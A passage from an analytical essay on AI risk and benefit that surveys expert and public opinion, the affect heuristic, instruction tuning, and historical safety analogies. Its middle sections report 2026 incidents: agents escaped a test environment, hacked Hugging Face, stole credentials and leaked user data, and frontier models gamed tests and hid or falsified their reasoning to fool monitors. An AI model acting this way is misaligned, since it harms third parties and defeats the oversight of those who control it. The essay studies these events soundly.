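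The choice of respondents can still change the answers greatly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to spend time on the subject, and AI had also advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey.

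The results bear somewhat on the claim that safety concern is a cover for other aims. AI Impacts found a median of at least 5 per cent among both university researchers and industry researchers. Most academics have no product to protect from competitors, so commercial advantage is a poor explanation for their worry, though it could still explain what a particular company says in public.

### Later surveys of researchers

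O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and published *What are AI researchers worried about?* in March 2026, based on 4,260 responses. Of the researchers, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. The team also asked them to write down their greatest worry about AI. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control.

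O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. It shows that few researchers think of extinction first, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist. The AI Impacts survey may also have exaggerated the concern by giving human extinction as an example, since some people will assign 5 per cent to a possibility they would never have raised themselves.

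Each team has criticized the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that treating researchers as forecasters hides their uncertainty, and they note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts says that the University College London survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent. The rates differ mostly because of how a response is defined. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6 per cent) started the survey, and the analysis used 4,260 (just over 4 per cent).

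Slightly more than half the researchers in the 2024 survey agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also much more likely to think that AI should advance as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that they were more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks. Optimism about AI's capabilities therefore seems to go with both more hope and more fear. But the hopeful and the fearful could be different people within the group, since only 5 per cent named these dangers as their main worry.

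Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) measured more directly how many people hold both views. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao's team surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with members of the public. The team sorted people statistically by how they rated AI's risks and benefits, and called those who rated both as high "ambivalent".

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
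|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common view among the scientists was that both the risks and the benefits were high. This view was about twice as common as a simply positive one. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. When required to choose, 77 per cent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly.

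Changes in researchers' views since 2023 are hard to judge because the later surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022 and 2023. Researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, with the date by which they gave it an even chance moving from 2060 to 2047, but the average probability they gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 per cent to 9. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon". Both large surveys therefore predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. They are better evidence that researchers can combine hope and worry than of how hopeful or worried researchers are now.

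### The public

The public is less hopeful about AI than experts are. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 US adults and 1,000 AI experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of the experts took a favourable view of AI's effects, compared with 17 per cent of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation. Support for regulation therefore isn't limited to people who dislike AI.

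Researchers and the British public differ mostly in how much good they expect from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with people in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Of the British public, 36 per cent did not believe that AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of researchers. But both groups picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries.

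*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which American voters rated risks to society as a whole as more likely and more serious than AI experts did. The paper also reports that public concern about AI has risen in the few polls that have repeated the same questions.

In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,519 American adults. Respondents saw both risks and benefits in AI, much like respondents to the university's 2022 survey, and their views had not become politically polarized. Politics matters more in Britain, where NatCen (2025), a social research institute, found that people with right-wing views were more likely to feel that AI's benefits outweighed their concerns.

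Researchers often ask whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but this question poorly identifies people who are both excited and worried. Someone who expects AI either to cure cancer or to kill everyone might say that the benefits and risks balance, and so might someone who expects both to be small. To tell these people apart, researchers have to ask about risk and benefit separately, as Bao and colleagues did.

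### Why the combination feels contradictory

High risk and high benefit often go together in real technologies. Societies tolerate dangerous things such as cars because they are useful, and tend to ban dangerous things that are useless. But the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they usually think it is.

In 1994, the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that this pattern was linked to whether people liked the technology. Those who liked it tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use their overall feeling about a thing as a shortcut for judging both its risks and its benefits. They tested this idea, which they called the affect heuristic, in two experiments.

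In one experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, while the others took as long as they liked. If people rely on their feelings when they have no time to think, the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit should be stronger in the hurried group, and it was. The researchers calculated the correlation across students for each item, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The average was −0.37 for the hurried group and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. However, the experiment was small, and when the researchers calculated the correlation within each student's own ratings, the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

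The other experiment tested whether information about risk would change people's view of benefit. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a passage about either the risks or the benefits of each one, and rated all three again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage contained nothing about benefits.

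This was only a tendency. The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction about half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the average change in participants' ratings of whichever one, risk or benefit, the passage did not mention.

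| What people read | Rating the passage did not mention | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four results match the original prediction, but reading about a technology's low benefits did not make people think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues also stress that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. People might just take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Some of the change could also be reasonable, since a person who learns that nuclear waste needs guarding for thousands of years may subtract that cost from the benefits.

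If people judge AI in the same way, a warning about losing control will make it seem less useful, and a promise of new medicines will make it seem safer. Someone like Clark, who is both hopeful and afraid, asks listeners to resist both effects, and they may conclude that Clark can't mean both halves of the message. The experiments measured how people rate technologies, not how they react to speakers, so this is an extrapolation. But it could explain why the two attitudes can seem to conflict even if, as the logical case for consistency suggests, they don't.

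PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes research led by Philipp Brauner with a representative sample of people in Germany. Across many possible developments, participants tended to see AI as risky, with limited benefits. This fits the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit, but Brauner acknowledges that the result may also reflect German culture or the team's choice of topics. How likely participants thought a development was had little or no correlation with how risky or beneficial they thought it would be. Capability optimism and outcome optimism thus appear to be separate in ordinary people's thinking as well as in theory.

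The ambivalent people in the survey by Bao and colleagues do not fit the inverse relation. Scientists may be exceptions more often because they have had longer to think about AI, which would be consistent with the time-pressure experiment. But they also differ from the public in many other ways, such as having built careers on the technology.

### Whether fear of extinction displaces other worries

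Critics of existential-risk warnings often say that the warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Some add that this distraction suits technology companies, which makes the objection similar to the cover claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the warnings have this effect.

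Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly American and the rest British. Some people read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, also how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

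Headlines about existential risks from AI made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause such harms. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the large number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

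The results count against a strong distraction effect, at least straight after people read a few headlines. They don't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of news coverage. The distraction hypothesis is about how one worry affects another, not about whether warnings of extinction make people less hopeful about AI. The experiments on nuclear power suggest that such warnings might.

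*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, cites it as support for a general rule that one concern about AI rarely displaces another. It adds that Hoes had dismissively called the existential threat "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias probably ran against the result. Gilardi, quoted by the University of Zurich, concludes more modestly that public debate should not be "either-or".

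Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats closer to home, such as losing their jobs or damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, so they were looking for messages that persuade people, which may not be the ones that best describe the risk.

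Worries that coexist in one person's mind can still compete for money and official attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against the idea that one worry distracts individuals from another, but says they leave open what happens to research funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between biased hiring software and runaway AI, even if it cares about both.

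## What AI systems in use show about control and benefit

Existing AI systems are far from superintelligence, but they allow a modest test of the claim that benefits depend on control. Developers can compare models trained to follow instructions with models that lack this training. They have also lost control of some systems and held others back because they feared what might happen.

### From predicting text to following instructions

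A large language model begins as a program that predicts how a text will continue. Early models were therefore knowledgeable but hard to direct. Someone who asked GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, how to boil an egg might get an answer or four more questions about cooking, because questions on the internet often come in lists.

To make GPT-3 do what users asked, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a method with three steps:

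1. People write good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second network, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits the rankings.
3. The first model practises on new requests. The reward model scores each attempt, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score well.

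In the second step, the gap between two scores serves as a prediction of which answer people will like better. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

When a reward model scores one response a point higher than another, this implies a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer it, and a three-point lead implies a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the model's scores to make the rankings people gave as likely as possible.

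Like the points in the boat race, the score is only a proxy for what people want. To keep the model from optimizing for it too strongly, the third step includes a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those it learned to give in the first step.

Ouyang and colleagues asked people to compare answers from their trained models, called InstructGPT, with answers from GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. This fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's request included a few examples of the task, so a carefully written request could achieve some of what the training did.

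GPT-3 already had its knowledge, and people got more use out of it once they could direct it. That supports the dependence claim, though the test favored the trained models because their training aimed at much the same thing it measured. On some standard language tests, the trained models did worse than GPT-3, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of this loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the third step.

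Today's leading chatbots have already been trained to follow instructions, often by newer methods like those *InstructionCP* (2024) describes, some of which learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. Developers now have to decide whether to add further safeguards to a model that already does roughly what people ask. The 2022 result is a poor guide to whether those safeguards would make the model more or less useful.

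Some safeguards clearly reduce the computing power available for other work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20 per cent to the computing power they need. If the total is fixed, that leaves 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, for the work itself. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, the monitoring would set it back by about seven weeks. The 20 per cent is for monitoring models, not training them to behave well, so it doesn't settle whether good behaviour itself makes them less useful.

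Following instructions is also only one part of control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes how models rewarded for passing tests become better at gaming them as they grow more capable, sometimes by getting round safety measures. Reinforcement learning made language models easier to direct in 2022, but it now contributes to behaviour that people find hard to control when developers use it with different rewards on much stronger models.

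### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased one. The models escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), they had chosen the company as a possible source of material for completing the test. They were still pursuing the goal their testers had set.

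Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's promises to state attorneys general, says around 700 AI agents took part in the attack. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. In some incidents, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

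OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but it did not know that it needed to. Not For Private Gain reports that a team at the company noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

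OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' safety measures. The new monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The alarm matters more than the ability to stop output quickly, because the delay in the summer was in recognising the danger.

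The episode also tests Agar's prediction that the first machines with harmful goals would be clumsy enough for programmers to notice and correct. OpenAI found the problem and tightened its controls while the damage was still limited. But the agents were not clumsy, staff misread the early signs for weeks, and the first repairs did not hold.

### What companies held back

In late July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for about two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search test reached a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. Kahn reports that the company again stopped training its most capable models and also stopped all other use of them.

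According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, training resumed on 1 October. Although OpenAI had fixed the gap it knew about, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems three weeks later.

Anthropic had similar trouble. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on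 the release of its next AI model*). It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers lose much less than the company does, because current models remain available, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes. For six weeks, they go without whatever the new model would have added. If each model helps to build its successor, later models may also arrive six weeks late, but this would still only postpone their benefits.

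Mills's report for Axios on 24 November describes a problem that could last longer. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers used to monitor models by having them write out their reasoning, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy whoever is checking.

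Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only what they produce. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident supports this, since one of the models involved had never been released.

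If the report is accurate, weak control is keeping very capable systems away from people who could use them. But the sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The report does have some support, because both companies responded without denying its central point and had already announced pauses.

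A delay of this kind supports the dependence claim less directly than the InstructGPT comparison does. Developers held models back because they judged them too dangerous, not because the models would have been useless. A bank, for example, might have made large profits for a year with a model that sometimes hides its reasoning. The delays show that developers will sometimes forgo a benefit until they have better control, though they could become less willing to do so under pressure from competitors.

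### Loss of control, misuse and unreliability

Developers also hold models back for reasons that have little to do with losing control. They may fear misuse, where a model does what a criminal asks, or find a model unreliable. Only a delay caused by the fear of losing control is direct evidence for the dependence claim.

In practice, concerns about misuse and loss of control overlap. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model in August after finding it much better at cybersecurity tasks than earlier systems. Criminals could misuse such a model, and it would also be more dangerous if it escaped on its own. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* treats Astra's abilities and the attack on Hugging Face as two separate causes of that month's slowdown.

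Anthropic's delay, too, is meant partly to improve alignment and partly to protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Stronger protection would make it harder for thieves to steal and misuse the model, and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Amodei explained the delay only briefly and did not say which danger weighed more. InfoQ reports that Anthropic also postponed the public release of some models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and restricted the internal use of another while it improved testing, monitoring and security.

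| What the company held back | Reason | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training, July and August | Attack on Hugging Face | Loss of control |
| OpenAI: some work on Astra, August | Skill at cyberattacks | Misuse and loss of control |
| OpenAI: top models, September | Agent reached the internet | Loss of control |
| Anthropic: release of some models | Weak filters | Misuse |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one model | Testing, monitoring and security | Mostly loss of control |
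| Anthropic: next model's pretraining | Weight security and alignment | Theft, misuse and loss of control |

None of these delays was mainly due to ordinary mistakes, though a mistake can be hard to tell apart from a loss of control. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. They may have misunderstood a vague instruction, as a new employee might, or they may have been pursuing a goal of their own. The operators need to know which, because a clearer instruction would prevent only the misunderstanding.

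An older case is even harder to classify. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company was unsure of its safety properties. That uncertainty could cover all three dangers, so the delay shows caution but not which kind of safety the benefits depended on.

### Benefits that arrived anyway

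AI has already brought some large benefits without good control. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* refers to OpenAI having a billion users. People also use things that waste their time, so use does not prove benefit, but so many people would be unlikely to have taken up chatbots if they got nothing from them. OpenAI was serving its customers in the same summer that it failed to contain models in its own laboratory. The strict claim that there are no benefits without control is therefore false for present AI.

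The milder claim still holds, partly because the users and the testers were doing different things. A chatbot that answers a question about a rental contract can give bad advice, but the user can ignore it and the company can withdraw the model. An agent being tested for hacking has tools that can do damage. People can benefit a lot from a poorly understood system if it has little power to act, but they need more control as they give it more power.

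The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence against the dependence claim. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been unproved since 1859. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model also helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Both models belong to the same general class of internal models that, according to Mills, many employees think are too dangerous to release. The models added to human knowledge before their developers had controlled them well enough for public use.

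Nobody had to trust Claude to accept the proof, which was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. Even if the model had bad intentions, the checker would have rejected a false step. Mathematics is unusual in allowing this kind of check. No program can confirm that a new drug has no side effects after ten years, or that a plan for reforming a pension system will be fair. When checking an answer takes a long time or is impossible, people have to rely more on the system that produced it.

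Checking the proof did not make the model safe to run, either. A system that writes a flawless proof could still break into another company's servers. Companies that use dangerous models to produce safe results still need to contain the models while they run.

Patients have benefited from AI in breast cancer screening. In a trial published in The Lancet, Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of scans radiologists had to read by 44 per cent, according to the medical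 news site ecancer.

The doctors did not need to understand every step of the program's reasoning, but control was still strong where it mattered. The program assessed images and could not act on its own, radiologists made the decisions, and a hospital could easily stop using it. The trial is therefore evidence that people can benefit from an AI system without fully understanding it, though in this case they also had control over it. It also shows how much researchers can learn by measuring results, as long as the system is not faking good behaviour.

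How far these examples apply to superintelligence depends on whether people could keep the same protections. Computers could still check a superintelligence's proofs. But if people limited it to proofs and scans, they would give up most of the abundance they hope for, which would come from letting it design things, run factories and make decisions. In those uses, people would find it hardest to check each result or take back the power they had given it.

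### What outsiders can check

Nobody can know what would have happened in 2026 if OpenAI had had better controls, or if it had not paused. The pauses may have prevented a worse attack, or they may have delayed useful models without preventing anything. It is also unknown how many more people would be using AI for important work if they trusted it more.

Comparing incidents before and after OpenAI's repairs gives only weak evidence about whether the repairs worked. The September incident was much smaller than the July one, which may mean that the new controls helped. The difference may also reflect the task, since the later agent was searching for information and the earlier ones were practising cyberattacks. The models were also changing over the same period.

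Most public information also comes from the companies. They choose which incidents to describe, and the same announcement can serve as both a warning and an advertisement for a powerful product. Outsiders can confirm some of this information. Hugging Face was a victim of the July attack and reported it, so OpenAI is not the only source for that incident. Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to Kahn's questions about this when the story was published.

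It is harder to confirm why a company held something back. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified in a court case that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that OpenAI had not said when the committee stepped in or why. Without the reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee was worried about losing control of the models, what customers would do with them, or whether they worked.

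## What earlier technologies show about safety and progress

Serious AI accidents are a recent problem, so both sides also argue from older technologies. Optimists point out that steam engines and aircraft became much safer as they spread, and that fear of nuclear power may have killed more people than nuclear power has. People who worry about superintelligence reply that engineers could learn from explosions and crashes only because nearly all of humanity survived them.

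Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in a draft essay, *Towards a philosophy of safety*, that safety is part of progress, not opposed to it. A century ago, companies sold new drugs after little or no testing, while today a drug must go through several stages of trials. The trials cost money and delay new drugs, but Crawford regards better testing as a medical advance like any other. Some readers complained that the draft ignored excessive safety demands. The revised version called safety one dimension of progress, alongside speed and cost, and discussed the trade-offs between them.

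Crawford's argument is another reason to think that optimism and concern are compatible, but it doesn't establish how much speed to give up for a given gain in safety.

### Steam boilers

Steamboats transformed travel on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the early nineteenth century, and their boilers often blew up. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, matched records of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Passenger travel grew more than sixtyfold between 1825 and 1860, to over 1.9 billion miles a year. The table shows their yearly figures averaged over three five-year periods.

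| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1847–51 | 9 | 105 |
| 1856–60 | 2 | 29 |

Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. Boat owners paid inspectors five dollars a visit, and the law didn't say what a boiler had to withstand. Langlois and colleagues found no sign that it worked. A second law followed in 1852, after seven explosions killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Inspectors now had to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also order repairs and license engineers. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile averaged about 63 per cent below the earlier trend.

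Explosions per mile had already fallen by four-fifths before the second law. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level fell and the metal overheated. A new pump that worked while the boat stood still removed much of the danger. Between 1831 and 1836, a government-funded team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside them turned into explosive hydrogen. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this kind of research may have improved safety more than the inspections did.

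People benefited from steam long before they made it safe, so the strict claim that benefits depend on control is false for steamboats. There is also little sign that the 1852 law held the industry back, since passenger travel rose by 39 per cent over the next five years. But although death rates fell, total deaths rose because people were travelling so much more. The figures imply that explosions killed about 30 people in 1825 and about 150 in 1851. With a technology that could kill everyone, the total risk matters more than the risk per use.

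Boilers on land took longer to improve. In 1880, boiler explosions in the United States killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58. ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, published its first boiler code, a 114-page book, in 1915. Since then, 49 states have written parts of the code into law.

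### Commercial aviation

Aviation is better evidence that safety can make a benefit possible. In the 1920s, leaders of the American aviation industry asked the government to regulate them. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, they believed aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential otherwise. Many thought passengers needed a reason to trust flying, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains, while opponents distrusted federal interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Its supporters were optimists about aviation who asked for restraints because they wanted it to grow.

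Their commercial motives did not make the rules useless, but large firms could also profit from friendly officials. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* describes the career of the Act's main architect, who became the first federal aviation regulator. In 1930, after leaving that job, MacCracken chaired meetings about airmail routes, and most of the contracts went to three big airlines. Smaller operators complained that the process was unfair.

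Flying has since become far safer. Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has calculated the worldwide risk of death each time a passenger boards a commercial flight. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the results:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
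| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

In aviation, unlike on the rivers, safety sometimes improved faster than traffic grew. On American airlines, the risk of death per flight fell from 1 in 2.3 million in 1967–76 to 1 in 10.6 million in 1977–86, according to Reason's *Safe Passage* (1990). The number of passengers almost doubled, so total deaths must have fallen by roughly half. Worldwide, accidents killed seven of the four billion people who flew in 2017, according to Barnett's *Airline Safety* (2019). In 2025, 394 people died on board, 241 of them on one Air India flight. Fatal accidents are now so rare that one year's deaths are a poor measure of safety. Over five-year periods, the rate of fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association.

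Barnett attributes the improvement to better technology, extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators, but the study measured the trend and did not test its causes. IATA reports that airlines on its safety-audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, while other airlines had 2.55. It also found that states had properly completed only 63 per cent of their accident reports for 2019–23, and only 19 per cent in Africa, which has the highest accident rate. These comparisons fit the view that inspection and investigation save lives, but they don't prove it, because a poor country may lack money for new aircraft and good runways as well as for investigators.

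### What the Comet's makers missed

Nielsen uses the de Havilland Comet as an example of engineers learning from crashes, but the details in the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* are less reassuring. De Havilland tested the aircraft more thoroughly than the rules required. It put a prototype cabin through 16,000 simulated flights before the metal cracked at the corner of a window, and a Comet only had to last for 10,000. But the company had previously pumped the same cabin up to twice its normal pressure, which made the metal at the corners more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had never had this treatment, and their cabins lasted only about 1,000 flights.

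In May 1953 a Comet jet airliner broke up near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and investigators blamed a thunderstorm. Another fell into the sea near Elba in January 1954, killing 35. The airline withdrew its Comets while de Havilland, the manufacturer, dealt with every cause anyone had thought of, but no one had thought of metal fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

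Investigators put a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the cabin split at a window. Airlines did not fly Comets again for four years, which gave Boeing and other rivals an opportunity. In 1956, new British rules required fatigue tests to use a cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

De Havilland lost its lead because of the safety work, but that work helped the whole industry build better jets. The company had been careful and had put a cabin through a demanding test. The cabin passed, but the company drew the wrong conclusion because that cabin differed from the ones it sold. Its first repairs then failed because it had fixed only the faults it could imagine. AI developers face both problems, and a system that behaves differently when tested would make test results even more misleading.

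### Nuclear power

After the reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, support for nuclear power dropped sharply and in many places never recovered, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A referendum the next year led Italy to phase out its existing plants and ban new ones. The disaster also ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a commentary on research by economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang into the accident's wider effect.

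This retreat may have killed many more people than the accident, because coal smoke is deadly. In 2005 the World Health Organization and other bodies estimated that Chernobyl's radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it, though estimates that include the rest of Europe are higher. Replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of early deaths a year from the extra pollution, according to a National Research Council study described in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009.

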